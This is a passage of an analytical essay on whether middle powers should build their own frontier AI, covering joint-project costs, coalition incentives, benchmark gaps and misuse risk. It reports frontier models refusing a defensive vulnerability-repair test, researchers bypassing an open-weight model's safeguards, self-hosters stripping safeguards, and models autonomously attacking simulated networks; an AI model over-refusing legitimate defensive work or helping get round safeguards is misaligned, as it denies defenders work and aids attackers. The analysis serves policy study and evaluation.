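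Europe's satellite navigation system, Galileo, is closer in motive. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that the United States kept the power to deny GPS to other countries in a crisis, and that Europe paid for its own system despite decades of alliance. But Galileo, too, had a fairly fixed target, because navigation satellites remain useful after someone launches better ones.

The essay proposes that middle powers keep access to American frontier AI as their priority, while national developers improve the best open-weight models and provide a fallback. This goal is smaller than repeating POSCO's success, and the steel comparison is more relevant to it, because price matters more than being the best when customers need only an adequate model. A country that hopes to reach the frontier itself is betting that progress will slow soon enough for it to catch up, and that being late won't matter by then.

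## The case for one shared project among several countries

Middle powers that can't afford to build frontier AI alone could jointly fund and own one developer that could compete with the American and Chinese leaders, instead of a dozen weak national ones. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* argues that they could share the fixed cost of training and still run the model in their own data centres.

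A strong joint developer could end a leader's monopoly on a dangerous capability, which a weak national developer can't do. It could also do more harm, because in the 2013 racing model a newcomer makes the leader less careful only if it reaches the top two, and a joint project would be trying to get there.

### A $500 billion plan

Leicht estimated the cost of such a project in *The Moonshot*, written days after the US government cut off Fable 5 in June 2026. He tells readers to take the essay either as a plan or as a reductio ad absurdum, which discredits an idea by showing what it would require. He ends by predicting that governments won't carry out the project.

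He would start with the European Union, Canada and Australia, since no single country could pay for the project or withstand American pressure. He would leave an open invitation to Britain, Japan and South Korea, but doubts they would be reliable members because they need American security guarantees. Other countries could pay for guaranteed access without full votes.

The developer would operate like a private company under a small group of powerful founders, because no other structure has produced frontier models. It would buy the useful parts of companies such as Mistral and Cohere but ignore their management, since many top researchers think those companies have failed. Governments would own the developer and pay most of its early costs. They could later sell some of their shares.

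Each country would also appoint a "project czar", a senior politician with a team of policy experts. The czars would explain the developer's needs to their governments and warn the developer when it was about to do something politically unacceptable. Leicht would keep them out of the technical work for fear that bureaucracy would slow it down.

| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Blackwell-class Nvidia chips, in data centres drawing 5–6 gigawatts | $275–300 billion |
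| Payments to keep voters, host regions and industries on side | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Renting computing power until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI agents to write code | $3 billion |

These items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion, a total Leicht calls an informed guess. The number of chips is his "best guess". He says he isn't an expert on chips or data centres and could be far off, though he is fairly confident about the order of magnitude. He calls the staff costs speculation. They include $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, who would cost at most $4.8 billion over four years at his rate of $5 million to $8 million a year each.

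The number of chips matters far more, because hardware makes up more than half the total cost. Leicht assumes the project would need about as much computing power as one major American developer has scheduled, since it would have fewer users to serve but more research to do. If half as many chips were enough, the total cost would fall by roughly $140 billion.

Abecassis and colleagues give much lower figures than Leicht in their blueprint. They project that the leading training run of 2028 will cost $6.6 billion and the leading cluster $20.6 billion, and they expect the necessary infrastructure to cost tens of billions. But they note that these figures cover one run and one cluster, and that leading developers may pay for several a year. Leicht also counts years of experiments and the AI agents that already do much of a developer's programming. His total is probably closer to what it costs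 to stay at the frontier, while theirs is closer to the cost of reaching it once.

The blueprint relies heavily on hardware that Europe has not built yet. In October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States had 79,000 H100-equivalents between them, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. The European Union plans to build five "Gigafactories" by 2027, each with more than 100,000 AI chips. Together they would supply about a sixth of the chips in Leicht's plan.

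A new method of building AI could make frontier models cheaper to build, and Abecassis and colleagues and ECFR both want middle powers to look for one. Leicht thinks this is unlikely to work, because a company with more chips and researchers would probably find the method first. Even if the joint project found it first, it might not keep the method secret for long. Researchers who change jobs take what they know with them, and the leading developers could then use the same method with more chips.

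### Chips, staff and American pressure

The US government could stop Nvidia from selling chips to the project. Leicht hopes Nvidia would lobby against that, because it wants more customers and has more influence in Washington than Anthropic does. If lobbying failed, the member countries would use what he calls the "coercion shield", a threat to withhold supplies that American AI depends on, such as European machines for making advanced chips.

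The shield would be weaker without South Korea, which makes many of the memory chips that the members would want to withhold. It might also fail once the project looked likely to succeed. Leicht assumes Americans would rather tolerate a project they expect to fail than put their own supplies at risk. They would have a better reason to accept that risk if they expected the project to work, and it might still be waiting for chips at that point. Leicht acknowledges that members who used their leverage this way couldn't also use it to bargain for access to American models.

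The project could probably hire the people it needs. Leicht wants about 3,000 technical staff, mostly from existing frontier developers, because they would bring knowledge of unpublished methods. He expects that knowledge to become harder to get through hiring as developers restrict what their employees know. The project would also need AI agents to write code, and the best are American. Anthropic already limits the help its best models give to people building competitors, so Leicht suggests buying agents from another company, perhaps OpenAI, until the project has its own.

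If all this works, Leicht expects a rough model a few months behind the frontier soon after the first data centres open, and a frontier model about two years after the launch. He thinks that model would help for about three months before the project needed a better one. To pay for later models, members might have to push their own companies to buy from the project even when American models were available.

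Leicht thinks a project that falls short of the frontier isn't worth building as protection against a cut-off, because a second-best model won't protect anybody if the United States withholds its best ones, and countries can import those if it doesn't. Abecassis and colleagues reply that even a failed project would bring researchers home and leave useful data centres and datasets. That is true, but $500 billion is a lot to pay for those benefits.

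Leicht also doesn't address the cases in between. A model a year behind would have been useful during the short cut-off in June, though a stored open-weight model could have done the same job far more cheaply.

### Four designs

ECFR proposes a looser "capability club" that would share research and computing. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) instead proposes a project led by the United States and modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that ran the first global satellite communications network.

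| | Moonshot | Blueprint | Capability club | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | EU, Canada and Australia first; Britain, Japan and South Korea invited | Countries with strong AI resources but too little scale to compete alone | EU and countries such as Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea | US, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea; others can join |
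| Funding | About $500 billion, mostly from treasuries | Money, chips, data or staff, in proportions still to be agreed | Public or private money, alongside the EU's €20 billion for Gigafactories | Members buy shares in stages |
| Voting | Full votes for core members only; no formula | Left to the founders | No rules | By shareholding, with 52% for the US; major decisions need two-thirds of votes and of founders |
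| Access | Members first; paying outsiders one rung below | Cheap, guaranteed access for members | Use of Gigafactories in return for money and access to members' own computers | Members can buy frontier chips; cooperative outsiders get cheap but restricted use of models |
| Safety rules | None specified; czars pass on governments' demands | Responsible development as a goal | None; joint regulation might come later | Limits on training outside the project, kill switches, divided control of models |

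ECFR leaves regulation for later because most middle powers currently care more about innovation. Waiting would make the club easier to start, but members could spend billions before deciding who controls the results.

Forethought's design would give one US-led project a monopoly on AGI, at least for a while. It would rely on allies to restrain the project from within instead of creating a rival to the United States. The author calls the note a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

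The voting rules are one detail that needs fixing. The United States would get 52% of the shares, the other eight founders 15% between them, and countries that agree not to train frontier models 10%. Later investors could buy the remaining 23%, but companies' shares would carry no votes. If companies bought all 23%, the United States would hold 52 of at most 77 voting shares, just over two-thirds. It could then meet the voting threshold for major decisions on its own, and only the requirement that six of the nine founders agree would restrain it. The draft treaty at the end of the note omits that requirement.

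### Intelsat, CERN and Airbus

Intelsat shows that allies can gain some control over a technology that the United States dominates. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed interim agreements in 1964. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, but important decisions needed another 12.5%, so it had to win over some Europeans. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped its share at 40%.

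Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969. It moved fast partly because the United States already had the technology, and the American company managing the system had ordered the first satellite before the allies signed. European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system but realised their technology was too weak. A middle-power AI project would have the same problem. Forethought lists such a project among the threats that could persuade Washington to share control, but the threat works best if Washington thinks the project might succeed.

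CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, gives its members particle accelerators that none of them would build alone. Twelve countries founded it in 1954, and its first accelerator started up in 1957. Members pay according to their national income, and CERN publishes its results for everyone. A physics laboratory can be this open because it has no customers to lose, and a discovery is still valuable if it arrives a few years late. A frontier AI developer needs to keep its methods secret and sell a product that competitors will soon surpass. The members of a shared AI project would also have competing companies, each wanting the new model first.

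Airbus is a closer match because it set out to sell a product in competition with established American companies. France and West Germany agreed to build its first airliner in 1969, sharing the development costs and dividing up the manufacturing. The aircraft entered service in 1974, but Airbus didn't deliver more planes than Boeing in a year until 2003. Airlines keep aircraft for decades, so Airbus, like POSCO, had more time to catch up than an AI project would.

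Airbus could give each partner part of an aircraft to build, but Abecassis and colleagues think an AI project should have fewer main sites than members, so that enough talented people work together. Some governments would therefore pay for jobs in another country. Intelsat faced similar pressure and awarded contracts in proportion to investment only if the bids were competitive on price and quality.

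Abecassis and colleagues also cite ITER, an international fusion project. Its partners signed their agreement in 2006 and are still building the reactor.

### When Washington offers a private deal

The United States could try to break up the coalition by offering one member a better deal. Leicht imagines Britain getting huge data centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls in return for leaving.

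Suppose a member has promised $40 billion and would gain $100 billion if the project succeeded, which it thinks has a 50% chance of happening. (These figures are invented.) Staying is then worth $50 billion, minus whatever it still has to pay. If leaving means losing all the benefits, the member should stay as long as

pV − r > D + R,

where p is the chance of success, V is what success is worth to the member, r is what it still owes, D is the value of Washington's deal, and R is any refund it gets for leaving.

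Early payment helps keep members in the project only if they can't get their money back. Before the member has paid anything, Washington can tempt it away with a deal worth more than $10 billion. Once the member has paid its full $40 billion, with no refund, Washington has to offer more than $50 billion. If the member could take the $40 billion back, a deal worth more than $10 billion would again be enough.

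One departure can also cause others. If it cut the project's chance of success to 30%, a member that had paid nothing would face a $40 billion bill for an expected gain of $30 billion, and would leave even if Washington offered it nothing. A member that had already paid half would owe only $20 billion more, so it would stay.

Leicht wants members to commit most of their money, talent and computing in a way that they can't simply undo by leaving. Members that tried to withdraw their stake too early would lose it. Money is the easiest of these to lock in, because a government could still seize a data centre on its own territory and researchers could resign.

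The US government can threaten a member country as well as bribe it to leave the project. A credible threat to cost the member $20 billion if it stays has the same effect as adding $20 billion to the bribe. Canada has reason to take such threats seriously, because Trump has suggested a 100% tariff on its goods if it makes a major trade deal with China, according to Global News' *Canada-Germany AI declaration signals further drift away from U.S*.

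Locking in contributions also traps money in a failing project. If the chance of success fell to 5%, members ought to stop and spend what was left on something else. Governments that foresee being unable to do so will be more reluctant to join. The coalition could release the money in stages as the project met technical targets, but each stage would give Washington another chance to make an offer. And no lock-in applies before a country signs, which is when Washington would have to offer Britain or Japan the least to stay out.

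### Who would control the project

A successful joint project could itself become dangerously powerful. Leicht's version would also absorb some of the companies that might have competed with it. He gives the founders a lot of freedom so they can move fast, but says little about who could stop them or whose instructions their models would follow.

Abecassis and colleagues expect a group of countries to share the technology more widely than a single country would, because members with different interests would struggle to agree to withhold it from everyone else. Their argument seems plausible for a complete ban on sales, but members could easily agree to charge outsiders high prices, since all of them would share the profits.

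Forethought proposes stronger controls. If engineers can make it work, each founding country would hold part of the encrypted model, and decrypting it would require the agreement of two-thirds of them. The countries' leaders would also have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project's rules should prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person.

These controls would be useful in a middle-power project too, but a kill switch that one member could use alone would make defection more damaging. A government that accepted Washington's deal could shut down the data centres as it left. Requiring several members to agree would prevent that, but would make it harder to stop an abuse that many of them supported.

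Countries outside the coalition would still depend on somebody else's AI. Forethought proposes giving them a share of the profits, and ECFR wants members to share the benefits with poorer countries. Neither plan would give outsiders much say in what the project builds, although a second reliable supplier would improve their bargaining position.

### What governments have agreed

By early November 2026, governments had agreed to share some computing and support a few organisations, but they hadn't announced a joint frontier developer. In February, Canada and Germany signed a declaration of intent on AI and launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). The declaration covers secure computing, research, commercial uses and talent.

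The closest thing to a shared champion is Cohere, which announced a merger with Germany's Aleph Alpha in April. In October, Canada promised Cohere up to $1.6 billion in stages (Global News, *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere*). In return, Cohere must keep its headquarters in Canada, create at least 1,000 technical jobs there and commit at least $1.7 billion to computing infrastructure by 2030. Even if the $1.6 billion were in US dollars, it would be about 0.3% of Leicht's budget.

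Canada and Germany have also announced investments in LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships* (2026). LawZero is looking for a safer way to build AI, and Leicht counts it among the long shots.

On October 30, Canada joined the European Union's shared supercomputing network. Canadian researchers and businesses can now apply to use JUPITER, a German supercomputer, according to BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*. JUPITER has about 24,000 chips, less than 1% of the number in Leicht's plan, and Canadians will have to share them with European users.

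The EU and Canada also plan to cooperate on AI models, but they have been cautious about closer political ties. Germany reportedly led efforts to remove a reference to associate EU membership for Canada from the summit statement (Anews, *EU, Canada launch new alliance for future with deals on defense*, 2026). A $500 billion project would require a much deeper commitment.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has called for like-minded countries to form coalitions that build AI as well as govern it, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). But the partnership Canada renewed with Britain in October covers only security standards, information-sharing and technical cooperation on testing, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026).

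## What a model behind the frontier can and cannot check

Until governments agree on a larger project, a middle power that wants its own model will get one that trails the frontier. Whether that model can check anyone's power depends on how far behind it is and what the country needs it to do. A mediocre model is enough for a ministry that only needs letters translated after losing access to foreign models, but probably not for an army facing an opponent with the best AI in the world.

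### How far behind the middle powers are

The testing company Artificial Analysis combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into its Intelligence Index. In early October 2026, Mistral's newest model, Large 4, scored 38 and the leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. According to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, Large 4 was the highest-scoring model on the index from any country except the United States and China.

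The gap has since nearly doubled. On October 27, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a harder index that takes 60% of its score from tests with private questions or answers. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* listed Large 4 at 26, and its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* listed Anthropic's newest model at 65. OpenAI's latest model came second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

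| Model | Country | Old index, early October | New index, October–November | Cost per index task, new index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | United States | Not yet released | 65 | $26.54 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | United States | Not yet released | About 62 | — |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | United States | 58 | 59 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | United States | — | 55 | $1.27 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | — | 46 | — |
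| GLM-5.3 | China | 45 | 32 | — |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | 38 | 26 | $2.06 |

Only about 6 of the 19 extra points come from Anthropic's new model. The other 13 come from the change of tests, because Opus 5.5 scores about the same on both indexes while Large 4 lost 12 points. Index points also don't measure usefulness, so Fable 5.2 isn't necessarily two and a half times as useful as Large 4.

When people say that open-weight models are close behind the frontier, they mostly mean Chinese ones. At least five of these outscored Large 4 in October. The strongest Chinese model on the new index is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot had not yet published its parameters when Artificial Analysis tested it, but promised to do so by November 4, according to 杨 (2026), *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. Among models that anyone could already download, GLM-5.3 and an updated DeepSeek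 model tied for the highest score, 32. On one test of coding and computer use, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every American model with 67%, while an early version of Large 4 scored 27%.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* measures the gap between open-weight and proprietary models in months. For each open-weight model that set a new record for open models, it calculates how much earlier a proprietary model had reached the same score. The lag was almost 10 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and had shrunk to between 2 and 3.5 months by June 2026.

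That estimate probably understates the lag, because it uses the old index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 3 points behind the leader on the old index and 12 points behind on the new one. Developers may have trained their models on some of the public questions, or open-weight models may be worse at the long research and coding tasks that now count for more. In either case, the lag of two or three months applies to Chinese developers on easier tests, and Mistral's lag is longer.

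### Keeping services running

To keep working through a cut-off, a hospital needs a model that can do its routine work and machines that nobody abroad can switch off. A trailing model can usually do that work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, write that many tasks already don't justify the price of Fable 5.2. Their benchmark covers fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading. It deliberately leaves out government, which suggests they don't expect ministries' paperwork to need the best model, though they didn't test this.

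Large 4 is also fairly easy to host. Compressed versions run on four to eight of Nvidia's recent chips, according to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*. The 768 chips that could host 12 installations of Kimi K3 could host 96 to 192 of compressed Large 4. A country planning for emergencies might reasonably prefer the weaker model for that reason alone.

This protection shrinks as organisations give AI harder work. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an Anthropic experiment in which Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 AI agents for eight days and produced a working operating system. A software company that relied on projects like that couldn't continue them with Large 4, and would have to stop the work or hire people to do it.

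Confidential government work needs a similar level of ability but stricter control, because officials must know who can read the data. Published parameters alone don't tell them that. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, argues that sovereignty also requires data centres that the country's own organisations own and operate, because of the US CLOUD Act. Mistral offers hosting in Europe that it runs independently of other digital providers, according to Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami*. France's armed forces ministry signed an agreement with the company in January, so at least one government that handles secret information considers Mistral's models good enough for some of its work.

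### Languages, values and judging other models

A model behind the frontier can still be the best in a particular language if its developer has better text in that language than anyone else. Mistral says it trained Large 4 on more than 160 languages, including every official language of the European Union. The Intelligence Index is of little use for judging how well that training worked, because Artificial Analysis tests mainly in English and measures other languages separately. An Estonian ministry should compare Large 4 with Fable 5.2 in Estonian before paying for either, since a far more capable model may write better Estonian even if it was trained on less of it.

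Protecting a country's values depends less on how capable its model is. Chatham House warns that a country aligned with a superpower may have to adopt that superpower's standards and values even where they conflict with its own. A national model avoids this problem only if people use it. A government can put its model in schools and courts, but pupils and judges may still use ChatGPT at home.

Training a modest model is good practice for judging foreign ones. Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres, so its staff have dealt with problems that people who only use finished models never see. The model itself helps less, because testers who use it to sift through a stronger model's answers will probably miss things that a better one would catch. The stronger model's developer can also still refuse testers access.

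### Cyber defence

A trailing model looks most impressive in security. Artificial Analysis has a separate Cyber Index that measures how well models find and repair flaws in real software. On one of its tests, CyberGym, a model has to reproduce a real vulnerability and then fix it.

| | Mistral Large 4 (early version) | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 82% | 0% | 1% |
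| CWE-Bench | 51% | 63% | 58% |
| DeepsecBench | 16% | 37% | 27% |
| Cyber Index overall | 50 | 33 | 29 |

The American models scored almost nothing on CyberGym because they refused to do it. They beat Large 4 on the other two tests, so Large 4 leads overall because it refused less, not necessarily because it is more skilled.

That willingness is still useful to defenders. Mistral's chief scientist, Guillaume Lample, told Journal du Net that some customers can't use closed models to defend themselves because they have little or no access to them. Mistral also argues that losing access in the middle of an attack is itself a security risk. The company has a commercial interest in both claims, but they are consistent with the CyberGym scores.

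An approved customer can get much more than the table suggests. OpenAI offers a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to security organisations it has vetted. In testing, the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Anthropic also takes applications for Mythos 5.2. A national agency with access to either model would use Large 4 mainly as a backup.

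An agency without it would benefit from an open-weight model, but the model need not be European. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from China's Xiaomi, scored 56 on the Cyber Index. Attackers can download the same models, so an open-weight release doesn't give defenders an exclusive advantage.

### What a follower does to the leader's price

A customer will pay a leader no more than the follower's price plus the difference in value between the two models. If V is what a model is worth to the customer and P is its price, the leader's highest possible price is

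P(leader) = P(follower) + V(leader) − V(follower).

Suppose the leader's output is worth 90 to a customer, and the follower's is worth 60 and is priced at 10. The leader can charge up to 40, because at that price the customer gains 50 from either model. If the follower improves until its output is worth 80 at the same price, the leader can charge only up to 20. The customer saves 20 without ever using the follower.

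When a customer has several alternatives, the one that offers the largest gain sets the ceiling on the leader's price. Suppose another American company sells a model worth 85 at a price of 15. The customer would gain 70, so the leader can charge no more than 20. A national model worth 60 at a price of 10 offers a gain of only 50, so it doesn't lower the ceiling. To lower it, the government would have to pay customers more than 10 to use the national model.

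Mistral is in roughly this position. On the new index, GPT-6.1 Sol scores more than twice as high as Large 4 and costs about 40% less per task. Even at its lowest effort setting, Opus 5.5 scores 35 at $0.98 per task, while Large 4 scores 26 at $2.06. Large 4 can still be the better buy for particular jobs. In Mistral's early results on a legal benchmark, it beats Kimi K3 and scores three times as high as GPT-6 Astra, so a law firm might have good reason to threaten to leave OpenAI. For most customers, though, another American model will be the better alternative.

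Recent prices are consistent with this. In November, Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, less than it had charged for the previous version. OpenAI then launched GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices, 20% below its predecessor's. The two companies were presumably watching each other, and a model scoring 26 is unlikely to have had much effect on their prices.

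A cheap model behind the frontier could have more influence if customers divided their work carefully among models. Matsuoka, a computer scientist at the Japanese research institute RIKEN, compares two ways prices could develop. Under "coupled" pricing, software sends each request to the cheapest model that can handle it, which forces the best models' prices down along with everyone else's. He assumes premium prices would then stay at seven times the mass-market price, so if the mass-market price halved, premium prices would too. Under "sticky" pricing, contracts, legal requirements and switching costs keep premium prices high whatever happens to the rest of the market.

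Coupled pricing would make any good, cheap model a check on the leaders, but the cheapest suppliers would have the most influence on prices, and in October those were mostly Chinese. A government could add to the price pressure without training a model because, as Matsuoka points out, publicly funded data centres can serve open-weight models without recovering their costs from users.

### When a supplier believes a threat to leave

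A threat to switch is credible when the customer would be better off carrying it out. In the example with one follower, suppose the leader raises its price to 45. The customer then gains 45 by staying, or 50 minus the cost of switching by leaving. The threat is credible if switching costs 3, but the leader can ignore it if switching costs 10.

A ministry can make its threat to switch from a frontier model to a national one more credible by keeping the national model running, storing its data in a form both models can use, and occasionally moving real work to the national model. Announcing a national AI strategy is not a substitute for these steps. Exaggerating the national model's abilities is difficult because the supplier of the frontier model can look up the published scores. But a ministry that has tested the national model on its own work may be able to show that those scores understate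 how well it performs.

The supplier also has to care about losing the customer. A company that makes a tenth of its revenue in Germany would listen to German ministries and hospitals if they threatened to leave together, but it might hardly notice one university. The threat to leave has little force when a government orders the cut-off, as Washington did in June, because the official who signs the order doesn't lose the sales.

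A follower still weakens that official's position by reducing the damage a cut-off would do. Suppose a country pays 30 for a leading model worth 90, for a gain of 60. Without a substitute, it loses all 60 in a cut-off. If it can switch to a follower worth 60 at a price of 10, it still gains 50, so it loses only 10 plus the cost of switching. A foreign government can extract far fewer concessions by threatening a loss of 10 than one of 60. This seems to me the best argument for having a trailing model available, and it holds even if the model wins no customers in normal times.

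### Armies, and leads too large to close

In war, a model's usefulness depends on the opponent's AI. A model that analyses satellite images well is much more useful against a neighbour that has nothing similar than against one that can analyse them faster and break into the computers that store them. A model behind the frontier can still do some military work. Mistral says Large 4 locates objects in satellite and aerial images better than GPT-6 Astra. But Large 4 couldn't protect an army's networks from an attacker with far better AI.

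A middle power may not be able to buy the best model either. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* explains that a superpower which expects AI to decide wars will treat it as a military resource and keep its best systems away from third countries. The middle power would then have to choose between a trailing model and no model. The trailing model is clearly better, but it doesn't restore the balance of power.

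Resisting an actor with a decisive lead would take either near-equal AI or something the leader can't do without. *how can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* describes a scenario in which the United States produces 99% of the world's GDP after such a lead opens up, with middle powers left behind by default. A trailing model would be nearly useless in that scenario. The post recommends that middle powers help the United States stay ahead of China in return for continued access, which doesn't involve building a rival model.

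### Four possible futures

The value of a trailing model will also change over time. Winter-Levy sorts possible futures into four scenarios by the speed of progress at the frontier and the size of the frontier premium, which is the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. In one scenario, Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large.

| Scenario | Progress | Frontier premium | What a trailing model is worth |
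|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Keeps basic services going but soon falls further behind |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Serves users shut out of the best models and stays useful for years |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Does most jobs, but needs constant replacement and has many cheap rivals |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Does most jobs for a long time, but so do its rivals |

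In Chokepoint World, adding chips improves models dramatically, and the leading developers learn to stop others from copying their models through distillation. The United States keeps its lead in chips and has good reasons to restrict access to its best systems. Other countries would badly need an alternative but would find it very hard to build a good one.

When the premium is small, a middle power can build a decent model, but it can also get one from many other suppliers. A national model therefore has its best chance under Tiered Access, where foreigners can't get the best systems and progress is slow enough for a model behind the frontier to remain useful. Even there, it has to compete with open-weight models from China.

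The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. The highest score on the new index rose from 58 to 65 within a few weeks, which looks like fast progress. The leading model's advantage over the best downloadable one depends heavily on the task. On a coding test that asks whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's changes, the best downloadable model scored 28% and the leader 46%. On a test of scientific research tasks, they scored 13% and 63%. A country could therefore be in Chokepoint World for its laboratories' work while its tax office has several good models to choose from.

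Matsuoka expects this split to widen. He projects that by 2030 a frontier training run will cost between $18 billion and $38 billion, while the cost of reproducing the previous frontier's abilities will fall towards $5 million. Going by Woodward and Rogoyski's figures, staying a year behind would cost about $2 billion by then, far more than Matsuoka's $5 million. Much of the difference arises because Matsuoka assumes that the follower starts with somebody else's open-weight model and can learn from the outputs of better ones. That is possible only while other developers keep publishing models and fail to prevent distillation.

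### Whether a free foreign model would do the same job

For continuity and price, a free foreign model is usually at least as good a check as a national one. GLM-5.3, stored on a Canadian hospital's own machines, is a better fallback by index score than Large 4, and the Canadian government did not have to pay to train it.

But the hospital can't make the Chinese developer publish the next version, and a stored model quickly falls behind newer ones. The older Mistral Medium 3.5 scores only 5 on the new index, so a ministry that had downloaded it and never replaced it would now have a very poor substitute for Fable 5.2. A national developer can keep releasing new versions as long as its government funds it.

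Trust is harder to fix, because testing can't rule out a backdoor. A country that trains its own model at least knows what went into it and who did the work. A government could sensibly use a Chinese model to summarise planning applications but refuse it for military planning, where that knowledge matters much more.

Controlling the hardware costs money whichever model a country chooses. Matsuoka cites a study in which the cost of producing a million tokens on identical chips ranged from $0.21 to $15.25, depending largely on how busy the chips were. A fallback that sits idle until an emergency is therefore expensive. Using it every day for routine work would spread the cost and give staff the practice that makes a threat to switch believable.

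The substitute doesn't have to be Chinese. Mistral has published Large 4's parameters, and Pierre Stock, one of its vice-presidents, told Journal du Net that copies spread across the internet would be much harder to cut off. Those copies protect Canada and Japan as well as France. Each country therefore has a reason to let another pay for the training, and if they all do, nobody will publish the next model. One or two well-funded open-weight developers outside the United States and China could give other countries most of the same protection, at much lower total cost than a separate programme in every country.

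## How much danger one more trailing developer adds

A country that publishes an open-weight model gives other countries a fallback, but it also gives attackers another model to download. How much harm this adds depends on the models attackers can already get, because they will usually choose the best one. If the best existing model has capability k and the new one has capability c, the new one adds max(0, c − k) to what they can do. For example, a model that is worse than Kimi K3 at everything adds nothing for an attacker who can run Kimi K3.

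Accidents are different, because a developer can lose control of its own model even if better models exist elsewhere. A trailing national developer could therefore add almost nothing to the risk of misuse and still make a loss of control more likely.

### What attackers can already download

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot planned to publish its parameters. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The Last Ones is the 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly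 20 hours to complete it.

| | GLM-5.2 (China) | Kimi K3 (China) | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws that gave the model full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps completed in The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Attempts that completed the whole attack | — | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 |

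Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks during the tests. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, but a criminal would still face them, so he or she might get more help from Kimi K3 than from a better American model.

UK AISI and CAISI call the results preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score rests on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route through it. The testers conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once somebody gives it a way in. Moonshot has since published the parameters under a custom licence, as TechInformed reports, so nobody can withdraw the model.

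Attackers already have a better model in GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. Anthropic's researchers used simple techniques to bypass its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but others have also found the model capable and compliant. The security company Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once and refused none of the offensive tasks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test.

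A new model at the level of Mistral Large 4 would add little to this and wouldn't make attacks much cheaper. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one long attempt at a simulated network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the older Claude models it tested.

A national model could still help attackers if its developer trained it on data that nobody else has. A state might use records from its biological laboratories and produce a model that is dangerous in that field but scores poorly on everything else. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results, so a poor hacking score doesn't show that a model is weak in biology. Safeguards wouldn't help much if the state published the model's weights. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI points out that people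 who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust.

If a defence ministry kept its model to itself, criminals couldn't use it unless they stole it, but no foreign institute could check what the model can do or how the ministry uses it. By contrast, outsiders could test Kimi K3 within a week of its launch because Moonshot offered it to the public.

### When a developer loses control

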